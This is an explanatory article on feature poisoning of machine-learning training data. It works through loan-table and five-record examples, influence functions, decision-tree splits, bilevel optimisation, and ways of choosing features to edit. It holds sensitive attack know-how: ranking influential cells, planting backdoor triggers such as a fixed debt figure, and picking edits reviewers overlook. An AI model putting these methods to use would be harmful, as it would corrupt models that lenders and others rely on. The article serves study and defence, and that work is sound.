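# Feature poisoning: small edits to influential features in training data and their effect on model reliability

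## What is feature poisoning?

Feature poisoning means deliberately changing input values in a machine-learning model's training data so that the model makes errors or behaves as an attacker wishes. The attacker usually leaves the correct labels in place. Feature poisoning is a type of data poisoning, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces to a 2006 attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms.

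A small invented table of past loans is enough to explain most of the vocabulary. A lender wants to use the table to predict whether a new applicant will repay.

| Applicant | Income (thousands a year) | Debt (thousands) | Years in job | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 8 | 7 | yes |
| B | 55 | 12 | 4 | yes |
| C | 48 | 5 | 9 | yes |
| D | 41 | 20 | 2 | no |
| E | 35 | 18 | 1 | no |
| F | 30 | 6 | 3 | no |

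Each row is a record. Income, debt and years in job are features, the values a model learns from. The last column holds the label, the answer the model learns to predict. Training searches for numbers, called parameters, that turn the features into good predictions of the label. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant. In this example, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. If the weights are 0.02 for income, −0.03 for debt and 0.01 for years in job, and the constant is −0.2, applicant A scores 0.87 and applicant D scores 0.04. A cut-off of 0.5 then classifies all six applicants correctly.

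The loss measures how far such scores fall from the labels. For a model that predicts a number, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, write it as

L(w) = (1/2n) Σ (f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ)² + λΩ(w)

where n is the number of records, xᵢ holds the features of record i, yᵢ is its label, w stands for the parameters and f(xᵢ, w) is the score. The last term penalises large parameters, which discourages the model from fitting noise. Training looks for the w with the lowest loss. The lender then tries the model on a held-out test set, past loans that played no part in training, because a model can fit its own training records closely and still fail on new ones.

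Suppose someone changes D's income from 41 to 58 and nothing else. With the same parameters, D's score rises to 0.38, and the squared error on that record rises from 0.0016 to 0.1444. Training will adjust the parameters to reduce that error, and the model will use the adjusted parameters to score every later applicant.

### Labels, features, or both

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker can change: only the labels in label manipulation (for instance, D's "no" to "yes"), only the features in feature manipulation, and both in data manipulation. Strictly speaking, feature poisoning is feature manipulation. The paper's experiments use data manipulation with newly inserted records, so their finding that stealthy attacks get past existing defences is only indirect evidence about edits to features.

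Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, make the same division but call the types label, input and data modification. They treat input modification as another name for a clean-label attack, but the two only partly overlap. In a clean-label attack, every altered record keeps a label that looks correct to a reviewer. If the attacker gave D an income of 5,800 thousand and left the "no" alone, that would be a pure feature edit, but it would not be clean-label, because any loan officer would query it. A clean-label attack also doesn't have to modify existing records. NIST uses "clean-label" wherever the attacker has no control over labels, which includes new files that an attacker submits to a threat-intelligence platform and that antivirus software then labels.

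Feature poisoning overlaps heavily with clean-label attacks, which explains much of the interest in feature edits. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, ranks clean-label attacks as stealthier than label flipping because each poisoned example stays consistent with its label and so passes an inspection that would expose a flipped label. This reasoning applies to feature edits small enough to keep the record believable.

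### Editing, inserting and deleting records

The three-way division doesn't specify whether the attacker edits existing records or adds new ones. Gong's Duke University lecture slides, *Data Poisoning Attacks to Classifiers*, list adding, deleting and modifying training data as separate capabilities. These require different kinds of access. Anyone who can submit a form can add a record, but changing a stored income requires access to the database or to a system that feeds it.

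An edit also poisons a larger share of the data than an insertion does, and it removes true data that an insertion can at best outweigh. Inserting one false record into the loan table leaves the six true ones in place, so one record in seven is poisoned. Editing D makes it one in six, and the model can no longer learn from D's true record.

Published definitions often group these attacks together. NIST refers to "inserting or modifying" samples, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), an earlier survey, also includes deletion. The description in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks* (2023) is closest to the editing case, with an attacker who slightly modifies a clean dataset to produce a close counterpart. Many of the best-known results come from inserted records or changed labels, and applying them to feature edits takes some further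 argument.

### Poisoning and evasion

If an applicant overstates their income after the lender has finished training its model, the false figure changes the model's input but not the model itself. Security researchers call this evasion, and it affects only the decision on that application. Poisoning happens earlier, in the training data, and its damage lasts until someone retrains the model on clean data.

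The distinction between training data and input is less clear for tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL. These models are already trained on large amounts of other data. When used, they take in a set of labelled rows (the context) together with the new case, and predict without updating their parameters. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, call an attack on those rows context poisoning. The rows serve as training data even though ordinary training has ended, so it seems reasonable to count edits to their feature values as feature poisoning. One attack in the study would not count, because the attacker changed no values and only chose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context, favouring rows close to the opposite class. On two network-traffic datasets, this caused no systematic loss of accuracy, even when such rows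 made up a fifth of the context.

### Types of attack

An indiscriminate attack raises the model's error overall. For example, if an attacker scrambles the incomes of half the past borrowers, the link between income and repayment weakens and predictions get worse for everybody. NIST calls this an availability attack and notes that ordinary performance measures usually reveal it, because the attacker wants a large drop in performance.

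A targeted attack changes the model's prediction for chosen cases and leaves its other predictions alone. Suppose the attacker wants the lender to approve a future applicant, G, who earns 36 thousand and owes 17 thousand. In a table of several thousand loans, the attacker edits the incomes and debts of a handful of repaid loans to be close to G's, and leaves their "yes" labels unchanged. The model then learns that people like G repay. NIST points out that an attacker who controls labels can do this much more easily, by inserting a few records like G's with the wanted label. For that reason, researchers have mostly studied targeted poisoning in the clean-label setting, where the attacker can change features but not labels. NIST adds that almost all of those methods have been tested only on images, so they provide less evidence about attacks on loan tables than their number suggests.

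A backdoor is a learned response that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, an attacker writes a debt of exactly 7.77 thousand into a number of records marked "yes". A flexible enough model learns to associate that figure with repayment and later approves anyone who declares it, while other applicants notice nothing. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, describes the usual form, in which the attacker adds samples containing the trigger and also assigns them the wanted label, so the typical backdoor is a case of data manipulation. A clean-label backdoor puts the trigger only on records that already have the wanted label, and according to NIST it typically needs more poisoned samples to work. Besides altering the training data, a backdoor attack requires someone to present the trigger once the model is in use.

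In a clean-label attack, the edited record must still fit its label. This limits the edit, not the attacker's aim, so indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks can all be clean-label. For example, if the attacker raises B's debt from 12 to 14, the record still looks like that of a person who repaid.

### The threat model

To judge an attack one needs its threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget.

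An attacker's goal includes whether to cause general harm or affect chosen cases, and what kind of error to cause. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues separate attackers who want any error from those who want a specific one, such as a systematic overestimate. A bank's competitor might be content with any error, whereas a fraud ring needs wrong approvals. Zhao and colleagues also list attacks that target something other than accuracy. Some widen the gap in outcomes between demographic groups, and others weaken a model's resistance to evasion.

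An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where they know the training data, the model and its settings, to black-box, where they know little or nothing and can at most send queries and read the answers. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the data and the model but not the defence. Attackers with partial knowledge commonly collect similar loans, train a surrogate model on them and plan the edits against it, relying on the edits to have a similar effect on the real model. Cinà and colleagues class this as a black-box attack and NIST as a grey-box one, so the label alone doesn't reliably show what a study assumed. Cinà and colleagues also count advance knowledge of the test cases as part of what the attacker knows. There is no particular reason to expect edits designed around applicant G to work for anyone else.

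Access means which values the attacker can change and how. A clerk may be able to change a stored income but not the repayment record, which comes from the payments system. In that case, feature poisoning is the only attack available. On a larger scale, some image collections distribute lists of web links and leave the pictures on the original sites. Some of the domains have expired, and whoever buys one can replace the picture behind a link while the link and caption in the list stay the same. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, puts the price of enough control for effective poisoning at roughly $1,000 in many instances and as little as $60 in some. *SAGE* cites earlier work according to which an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 items.

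The attacker's budget has two parts, the number of records the attacker can alter and the distance each may move, and one can be traded for the other. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that an attacker who fears detection often does better to alter more records by less, particularly where the data come from many identical devices that share a vulnerability. Distances vary enormously between studies. Nassiri and colleagues measured their backdoor triggers in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. Their fixed trigger set the chosen features to 10 standard deviations above the mean, while the gentlest of the others added 0.25. In the loan table, a standard deviation of income is about 11 thousand, so the fixed trigger would set income to around 156 thousand and the gentle one would raise it by not quite 3 thousand. Only the gentle trigger is a small edit, though both would count as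 "altering one feature".

### Two meanings of "feature"

Sources use these terms inconsistently. eCampusOntario's *Attack Method and Examples*, part of an open textbook, uses "input feature manipulation" to mean changing features and labels together, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues would call data manipulation. eCampusOntario's *Introduction* to the same chapter lists "poisoning features" beside flipping labels, which suggests that the two are separate.

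The word "feature" itself causes more serious confusion. In a loan table it means a column, and in an image it can mean a pixel. Researchers also use it for the internal numbers that a neural network computes from each input before giving an answer. Zhao and colleagues use "feature space attacks" to mean attacks that move a record's internal representation until it nearly coincides with that of a chosen target. The attacker does this by changing pixels, under a separate condition that keeps the picture looking much the same. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) likewise uses "feature insertion" to mean making a model learn a new internal representation, not adding a column.

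A feature-space attack that leaves labels unchanged is one kind of feature poisoning, aimed at the network's internal representation. Editing incomes in the training data to mislead a linear model is also feature poisoning, though a linear model has no internal representation to change.

"Influential" can describe either a column or a row. An influential feature strongly affects the model's predictions. With the weights above, moving income across its full range in the table changes the score by 0.64, compared with 0.45 for debt and 0.08 for years in job. An influential record is one whose alteration or removal would noticeably change the trained model. F is a good candidate, as the only borrower with a small debt who failed to repay. Without F, debt alone separates the people who repaid from those who did not. Researchers estimate a single record's influence with influence functions, formulas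 that approximate the effect of a change without retraining. An attacker who can change only one cell would look for an influential feature in an influential record, and F's debt is an obvious first choice.

### Three hard cases

If a factory sensor drifts out of calibration and reports every temperature two degrees too high, a model trained on its readings learns from false features. This is not poisoning, because nobody intended it. NIST's taxonomy excludes non-adversarial failures, and *AI Data Security* reserves "poisoned" for malicious modification and lists unintentional errors as a separate risk. If an intruder had shifted the calibration to mislead the model, the same readings would be feature poisoning. Such an attack is plausible. NIST describes industrial plants whose operators retrain attack detectors on data collected during operation, which lets an attacker imitate the signals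 of corrupted sensors until the detector classifies them as normal.

If a clerk types a monthly income into a field meant for yearly income, the mistake is not poisoning, because it is unintentional. An attacker can pick the records that matter instead of leaving the errors to chance. The available comparison of random and targeted changes concerns labels, not features. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* reports a study in which randomly flipping 40% of the labels degraded a common type of classifier, and Zhao and colleagues describe later work in which flipping a small, well-chosen subset did far more harm than random flipping. Features probably behave similarly, but these studies do not test that.

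The applicant who misstates their income is the hardest of the three cases. The falsehood is deliberate, but at first it is an attempt at evasion, aimed at one decision by an existing model. A year later the lender adds the loan to its training data, with the false income and the true outcome, and the next model learns from it. Whether this counts as poisoning depends on the applicant's purpose. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) describes poisoners as people mainly concerned with guiding the model in a certain direction, and this applicant only wanted a loan. The record is contaminated, but the applicant did not poison it. A broker who coaches two hundred clients to misstate their incomes in the same way, so that next year's model will favour a certain profile, is poisoning the data, though strictly by inserting new records with false features rather than editing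 existing ones. Whether applicants act alone or are coached by the broker, the payments system supplies correct labels, and the lender cannot tell the two situations apart from any single row.

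## Why can a small edit to a few values change a whole model?

Honest mistakes in a feature already distort a model, and they do it in a predictable way. Suppose a lender fits a straight line to predict a label y from a single feature x, and random errors, unrelated to either, have crept into the recorded values of x. Random errors in y would make the slope less certain but leave it right on average. Errors in x flatten the slope, because they spread the x values out without moving y to match. In a large sample, the fitted slope equals the true slope times

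var(x) / (var(x) + var(noise))

where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Noise with a tenth of the feature's variance gives a factor of 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so the model understates the relationship by 9%. That takes errors throughout the column, with a typical size of about a third of a standard deviation.

### Random and chosen edits

Someone who chooses which values to change, and in which direction, needs much less. For example, suppose five records have equal features and labels, x = y = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2). The least-squares line through the origin has slope Σxy / Σx² = 10/10 = 1. The table shows what happens when someone edits the feature but not the labels.

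| Edit to the feature | Σxy | Σx² | New slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 0 becomes 0.5 | 10 | 10.25 | 0.976 |
| 2 becomes 2.5 | 11 | 12.25 | 0.898 |
| 2 becomes 1.5 | 9 | 8.25 | 1.091 |
| All but the 0 move 0.5 away from zero | 13 | 17 | 0.765 |
| All but the 0 move 0.5 towards zero | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |

Adding 0.5 to the value 2 lowers the slope about four times as much as adding 0.5 to the value 0. After the edit to the 2, the model predicts 8.98 instead of 10 for a new case with x = 10.

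The last two rows show how much the direction of each change matters. Each of the four non-zero values can move up or down by 0.5, which gives sixteen combinations. The slope averages about 0.95 across them, so a person moving the values at random would usually do little harm. But an attacker can pick the combination that gives 0.765 or the one that gives 1.4.

This advantage grows as the edits get smaller. Suppose a large dataset has a bell-shaped feature and a label equal to it, and every value of the feature is shifted by a tenth of a standard deviation. If the shifts have random signs, the slope falls by about 1%. If they all point away from the mean, it falls by about 8%. Halving the edits reduces the random damage to about 0.25% but the directed damage only to about 4%, because random damage is roughly proportional to the square of the edit size, while directed damage is roughly proportional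 to the size itself. Neural networks show a similar contrast. In *Infusion*, Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found that random noise of the same maximum size as their calculated edits to training images had almost no effect.

### The influence of one edit

Statisticians wanted to know which records matter long before anyone worried about poisoning. In *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, Cook (1977) proposed a measure of how far the fitted coefficients move when an analyst deletes one record. It multiplies the scaled squared residual, which shows how badly the record fits the line, by a quantity that depends on leverage, which is how unusual the record's features are. Both are needed to judge a record's influence. In one of Cook's examples, a regression of US employment on six economic variables for 1947 to 1962, 1956 had the largest scaled residual, but deleting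 1951 would have moved the coefficients most.

In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied this line of work to modern machine learning and extended it from deleting a record to editing its features. Their formula follows from a short calculation.

Let z be a training record, L(z, θ) its loss under parameters θ, R(θ) the average loss over all n records, and θ̂ the trained parameters, where R is lowest. At that point the gradient of R, written ∇θR, is zero, meaning that no small change in any parameter would lower the average loss. Now an attacker replaces z with z + δ, where δ is the edit, with a zero for every value left alone. The parameters move by some amount Δθ to a new minimum, where the gradient must again be zero:

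∇θR(θ̂ + Δθ) + (1/n) [∇θL(z + δ, θ̂ + Δθ) − ∇θL(z, θ̂ + Δθ)] = 0

If Δθ is small, the first term is approximately H Δθ. H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R, and it describes how steeply the average loss rises as the parameters move away from θ̂. Inside the brackets, Δθ makes little difference, because the factor 1/n already makes that term small. Solving for Δθ gives

Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇θL(z + δ, θ̂) − ∇θL(z, θ̂)]

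For a small edit, the difference in the brackets is roughly proportional to δ, which leaves

Δθ ≈ −(1/n) H⁻¹ [∇z∇θL] δ

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. δ is the size and direction of the edit. ∇z∇θL is a table of rates, one for each pair of parameter and feature, that converts a change in the record into a change in the record's gradient. H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, converts that change in gradient into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. The parameters move little in directions where the loss on those points would rise steeply. The factor 1/n is the record's share of the average, and the minus sign is there because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

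For the five records, the loss is ½(θx − y)². Its gradient is (θx − y)x, and the rate at which that gradient changes with x is 2θx − y. At θ = 1, with y = x, this is simply x. H is the average of x², which is 2. An edit of 0.5 should therefore change the slope by

Δθ ≈ −(1/5) × (1/2) × x × 0.5 = −0.05x

or −0.1 for the record at 2 and 0 for the record at 0. The true changes are −0.102 and −0.024. The small miss at 0 comes from the squared term that the formula leaves out, the same term through which random noise flattens a slope.

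An attacker usually cares about the prediction for some case, not the parameters. Multiplying Δθ by the gradient of that case's loss estimates how much the edit changes that loss. The whole calculation requires no retraining, so an attacker can compare thousands of possible edits using roughly as much compute as a few training runs.

Deleting a record and editing it can have very different effects. If an analyst deletes the record at 2, the slope of the remaining four is still 6/6 = 1, because the deleted record lies on the line and its gradient is zero. Editing the same record by 0.5 moves the slope by a tenth. A review that looks only for records whose deletion would change the model could miss some of the records where an edit would change it most.

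### From one record to many

One small edit to an ordinary record in a large dataset changes the slope very little because of the factor 1/n. If the five records appear a thousand times each, adding 0.5 to one of the 2s lowers the slope by about 0.0001. Adding 0.5 to all thousand 2s lowers it to 0.898, as in the dataset of five. The effect of such edits depends on the share of records edited, not their number.

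The effects of several edits add up if they push the parameters the same way. In the set of five, moving the 2 to 2.5 and the −2 to −2.5 lowers the slope to 0.828, a little less than twice the effect of one edit. Moving the 2 to 2.5 and the −2 to −1.5 lowers it only to 0.952, because the main effects cancel and only the squared terms remain. In general, the main effects of k edits grow in proportion to k if the edits push the same way, and to the square root of k if their directions are random. A hundred edits therefore have about a hundred times the effect of one in the first case and about ten times in the second.

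This dilution does not occur when a feature is nonzero in only a few records. Suppose a column contains 1 for four records and 0 for the rest, and consider only that column's weight in a squared-error model. The average of x² in the column is 4/n, so H⁻¹ is n/4, and multiplying by 1/n gives 1/4, whatever the size of the dataset. Each of the four records therefore counts as much towards that weight as it would in a dataset containing only those four.

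Koh and Liang trained a model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital. They first removed 20 children who had not been readmitted, which left four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then wrongly classified many children in the test set. For one such child, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. This is only indirect evidence about feature poisoning, because they removed records rather than changing features. But it shows that a few records can control what a model predicts for a small group, however large the rest of the dataset is. This suggests that predictions are most vulnerable to a small edit when they are for people about whom the lender has little data.

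### Why decision trees behave differently

A decision tree predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is income at most 44.5?", and gives the same answer for everyone in the same final group. Its predictions jump at each cutoff and stay flat in between, so they provide no useful gradient. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) gives this as the reason gradient-based attacks do not carry over to trees.

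In order of income, the borrowers in the loan table are F (30), E (35), D (41), C (48), B (55) and A (62). The first three did not repay and the last three did. According to scikit-learn's *Decision Trees*, the guide to trees in a widely used Python library, the standard method tries a cut midway between each pair of neighbouring values and keeps the one that leaves the two sides least mixed. A common measure of mixture is Gini impurity, which for two labels equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of "yes" records in a group. It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix. The method averages the impurity of the two sides, weighted by their size. A cut at 44.5 separates the borrowers perfectly and scores 0.

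Three edits to this column have very different effects:

- Raising A's income from 62 to 620 does nothing to the tree. The order stays the same and the chosen cut stays at 44.5. In a linear model, an edit of that size would swamp the other five records.
- Raising D's income from 41 to 47 keeps the order but moves the cut to 47.5. The tree still classifies all six borrowers correctly, and only new applicants who earn between 44.5 and 47.5 get a different decision.
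- Raising D's income from 41 to 58 puts D between B and A, and no single cut now separates the labels. The best is at 41.5, with a score of 0.25. If the tree goes on splitting until every group is pure, it adds cuts at 56.5 and 60, and it then refuses applicants who earn 58 while approving those who earn 45.

The third edit can also change which feature the tree uses, if it has others to choose from. In the loan table, everyone who repaid had been in their job for at least four years and everyone else for three at most, so a cut at 3.5 years separates the labels perfectly, as income did before the edit. After the edit, only years in job does, so a tree that used to split on income will split on years in job instead. The scikit-learn guide warns that small variations in the data can produce a completely different tree, and it recommends combining many trees to reduce the problem.

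The first and third edits, of 558 and 17, show that the size of a change matters little by itself. *Classification and Regression Trees*, the 1984 book behind the standard method, states that changes that keep the order of a feature's values do not affect trees. *Ranking Perspective for Tree-based Methods with Applications to Symbolic Feature Selection* (2024) analyses splits in terms of ranks for the same reason. In *Splitting matters*, Galili and Meilijson (2016) note an exception for new cases that fall in the gap around a cut, as in the second edit above. The gap narrows with more data. In their simplest setting, putting the cut at the edge of the gap could misclassify about 9% of new cases with 10 training records and about 0.9% with 100.

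This principle applies when the training data and later cases are changed in the same way, but a poisoning attacker changes only the training data. If an attacker multiplied all six stored incomes by 1.2, their order would stay the same and the tree would fit its training data as well as before, but the cut would move to 53.4. A new applicant who truthfully declared an income of 50 would then be refused.

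Calzavara and colleagues explain that one change to the training data rarely alters the first cut in a decision tree, which depends on the whole training set, but is more likely to alter cuts lower down, where fewer records remain. Their attack flips only labels, but the argument should also apply to edited features, because the choice of cut depends only on how many records of each label fall on either side. Moving a record across a cut changes those counts, just as flipping its label does.

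### Where the formula fails

The formula is a linear approximation, so it is accurate only for small edits. If the attacker changes the 2 in the five-record example to 12, the formula predicts that the slope will fall by 2, from 1 to −1. The true slope after the edit is 30/150 = 0.2, and no edit to that record could lower it to −1.

A larger dataset only partly fixes this. With a thousand copies of the five records, changing a single 2 to 12 lowers the slope by 0.0118. The final formula predicts a drop of 0.002, about a sixth of the actual change. The earlier version, which uses the actual difference between the two gradients instead of a rate multiplied by δ, predicts a drop of 0.012. Koh and Liang recommend that version for text, where an editor must replace whole words and cannot change them by small amounts, although they did not test attacks on text. It works well when the edited record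 is a small share of the data, but in the dataset of five it predicts a change of −12, which is less accurate than the final formula's prediction.

Sharp corners in the loss cause a different error. Koh and Liang tried the method on a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss is zero for records far enough on the correct side of its boundary and rises in a straight line for the others. The second derivative does not reflect how close a record is to the corner, so the estimates greatly overstated the effect of removing records. When they calculated the estimates with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the correlation between predicted and actual changes rose to 0.95.

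Neural networks break a more basic assumption of the derivation, which is that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped with a single lowest point) and the model has reached that point. A network's loss has many valleys and flat stretches, and engineers often stop training before the loss settles. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that the Hessian then often has zero or negative curvature in some directions. Zero curvature makes the Hessian impossible to invert, because that would mean dividing by zero, and negative curvature makes the formula move the parameters in the wrong direction.

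The usual remedy is to replace H with G + λI. The Hessian of a network is the sum of two parts. One comes from the way the loss curves as the network's output changes, and the other from the way the output itself curves as the parameters change. G, the Gauss–Newton matrix, keeps only the first part, which is never negative for the usual losses. λI, the damping term, adds a small positive constant λ to the curvature in every direction, so that the inverse always exists. The formula becomes

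Δθ ≈ −(1/n) (G + λI)⁻¹ [∇z∇θL] δ

In the five-record example, the model is linear, so the discarded part is zero and G equals H. With λ = 0.1, the predicted change for the record at 2 is −0.095 instead of −0.1. Damping matters much more in flat directions, where G is close to zero and the predicted change depends almost entirely on the analyst's choice of λ.

*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) calls the damped Gauss–Newton matrix standard practice, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reports that it tends to work well. For large networks even this matrix is too big to invert, so researchers compress it further, commonly with EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer method that Rosser and colleagues use. These shortcuts make influence estimates less accurate. In a controlled classification task, Hong (2025), in *Better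 Hessians Matter*, found that closer approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better estimates. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) argues that classical influence functions break down for deep networks, and proposes avoiding the Hessian altogether by randomly sampling parameters near the trained ones.

The evidence that damped estimates match actual effects is encouraging but limited. Koh and Liang trained an image network with 2,616 parameters, which had not converged, and compared the predicted and actual effects of removing each of the 100 most influential training images. The correlation was 0.86, but the experiment did not test feature edits or large networks.

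Their experiments with edited pixels and unchanged labels explain more directly why a small edit can be enough in a network. The edits changed the pixel values by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but they moved the images by about the full average distance in the network's internal representation. The network's layers had amplified the edit before it reached the part of the model that the researchers were retraining. The edits also pushed images in directions in which the other training images varied little, where the resistance described by H⁻¹ is weakest.

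Finally, the formula compares two nearby minima, but real training takes many steps, and small errors in the approximation accumulate along the way. Rosser and colleagues calculated their edits from a nearly finished model and found that the effect generally faded as they retrained for longer. An attacker who edits a dataset before training begins is therefore likely to have a smaller effect than the formula predicts.

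## How are the features and records to be altered chosen?

An attacker editing a training set must decide which columns to change and in which rows. The loan table has 18 feature values, but a bank's real table may have millions, so the attacker needs a way to rank them.

### Ranking features

The simplest way to rank the features of a linear model is by the size of their coefficients, or weights. This works only if the features share a scale. In the loan model, debt has the largest weight, but income varies more, so it affects the scores more. Analysts usually rescale the features before comparing weights.

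Permutation importance works for any model. An analyst shuffles the values in one column, leaves the others unchanged and measures how much worse the model performs. Suppose the analyst reverses the incomes in the loan table, so that A gets F's income, B gets E's and so on. The model then classifies three of the six borrowers correctly. Reversing the debts instead leaves four correct, and reversing the years in job leaves all six correct. In practice, analysts average the results over many random shuffles.

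Shapley values, which cooperative game theory uses to share a joint payoff among players, can divide a single prediction among the features. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when the feature's value is revealed, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used set of methods for calculating or approximating these values. For a linear model with unrelated features, a SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. Applicant D's SHAP values are −0.08 for income, −0.26 for debt and −0.02 for years in job, which together lower the average score of 0.40 to D's score of 0.04. Debt therefore explains most of D's low score, even though income matters more across the table.

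*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) sums each feature's SHAP values across a dataset in two ways. The signed sum shows which class the feature favours, and the sum of absolute values shows how much the feature matters overall.

### Ranking records

An attacker can use influence functions to rank records. These estimate the effect of changing each feature of each record, so they rank every cell in the table and show whether to raise or lower its value. As with coefficients, the attacker first has to put the features on a common scale, because adding one year to the length of a job is a larger change than adding one thousand to an income.

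Some attacks do not target particular records. *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020) randomly picks the training records to replace, flips their labels and then searches for the most damaging feature values.

A ranking also ignores the way edits can cancel out, so the ten highest-ranked cells are not necessarily the best ten to change together.

### Bilevel optimisation

Finding the best set of edits is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another. For an indiscriminate attack, it is

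maximise A(θ̂(δ)) over all edits δ within the budget,
where θ̂(δ) is the θ that minimises R(θ, δ)

R is the average training loss on the edited data, and θ̂(δ) denotes the parameters the victim gets by training on that data. A is the attacker's measure of success, such as the trained model's error on clean cases. The victim's training is the inner problem, and the attacker's choice of edits is the outer one. In a targeted attack, as Zhao and colleagues explain, both problems become minimisations, because the attacker wants a low loss on the chosen cases when they are labelled with the wrong answer.

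The attacker can't try every option. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 records out of 1,000, before deciding how to edit them, and testing each choice means training a model. *Penalty Method for Inversion-Free Deep Bilevel Optimization* (2019) points out that bilevel problems are NP-hard even when the outer problem is linear and the inner one quadratic. This means that for every known exact method, the time needed in the worst case grows extremely fast with the size of the problem.

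Gradient methods start from some set of edits, work out which small change would most help the attacker, make that change and repeat. They can find a damaging attack but miss the worst one. In the five-record example, where the features and labels were both (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and the slope was 1, suppose an attacker wants the lowest possible slope. The attacker may change the feature of the record at 2 to any value a between −7 and 7, leaving its label at 2. After retraining, the slope is (6 + 2a)/(6 + a²). Raising a from 2 lowers the slope, so a gradient method keeps raising it and stops at 7, where the slope is 0.36. The best choice for the attacker is near −6.9, where the slope is −0.15, but lowering a from 2 first raises the slope, to a peak of 1.15 near a = 0.87.

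To calculate each step, the attacker needs to know how a change to the training data affects the trained parameters. For simple models, researchers derive this effect much as they derive the influence function. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) traces this approach to a 2012 attack on support vector machines. The approach takes a lot of computation for large networks because it involves the Hessian.

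*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) avoids solving the inner problem fully. The attacker runs a limited number of training steps, then works backwards through them to calculate how changing a training value would have altered each step. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the 2017 experiments applied this only to a single-layer network, and later work extended the idea to realistic ones. Zhao and colleagues describe a further development called Witches' Brew, which uses "gradient alignment" to find edits that make ordinary training push the parameters in the same direction as training directly for the attacker's desired error.

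Most of these attacks insert records or change labels, but the mathematics works equally well for edits to features. *Bilevel Optimization with a Lower-level Contraction* (2022) comes close to pure feature poisoning, since its attacker adds a little noise to existing images of handwritten digits and leaves the labels alone. The training set had 45,000 images of 784 pixels each, so an attacker who could edit all of them would have about 35 million values to choose. A method that solved the inner problem from scratch for each update of the noise did more damage than methods that updated the model and the noise together in single steps.

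### Important or unimportant features?

Changing an important feature should have more effect, but changing an unimportant one may attract less attention. Researchers have debated this trade-off mainly for evasion, so their evidence comes from test-time attacks rather than poisoning.

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, argue that attackers should alter features that look unimportant. In their example, a loan officer will check an applicant's income closely, so an applicant who falsifies the form does better to misstate something that looks irrelevant, such as the number of pets. Their algorithm, LowProFool, searches for edits that change the decision and penalises changes to important features. On four credit datasets, it succeeded against a neural network in 86% to 97% of cases. DeepFool, an attack without that penalty, succeeded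 in nearly all cases, and LowProFool's edits were on average 1.7 times as large as DeepFool's. The study used each feature's correlation with the label as a stand-in for loan officers' judgement of its importance, and didn't test whether they would notice either kind of edit.

*Feature Importance Guided Attack, a Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack for Tabular Datasets* (Gressel, Hegde and colleagues, 2021) presents FIGA, an attack that ranks the features and moves the most important ones towards their averages in the class the attacker wants to imitate. The attacker needs to know the features' average values but nothing about the model. Across four phishing datasets and one financial dataset, FIGA succeeded 94% of the time on average. On the main phishing dataset, a large enough change to a single feature could defeat logistic regression and the two neural networks, while the tree-based models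 required much larger edits, usually spread over 15 to 30 features. The success rate was lower when the researchers had to produce working phishing pages, but the paper gives two figures for it, 13.05% in the abstract and 52% in the introduction.

These two positions are more compatible than they seem, because a feature that an expert considers unimportant may still matter to the model. Ballet and colleagues attribute LowProFool's success to this mismatch. Gressel and colleagues were concerned with a different observer, the visitor to a phishing page, who doesn't see hidden code. The attacker can therefore change important features without changing how the page looks. An attacker would ideally choose features that the model relies on and the reviewer ignores.

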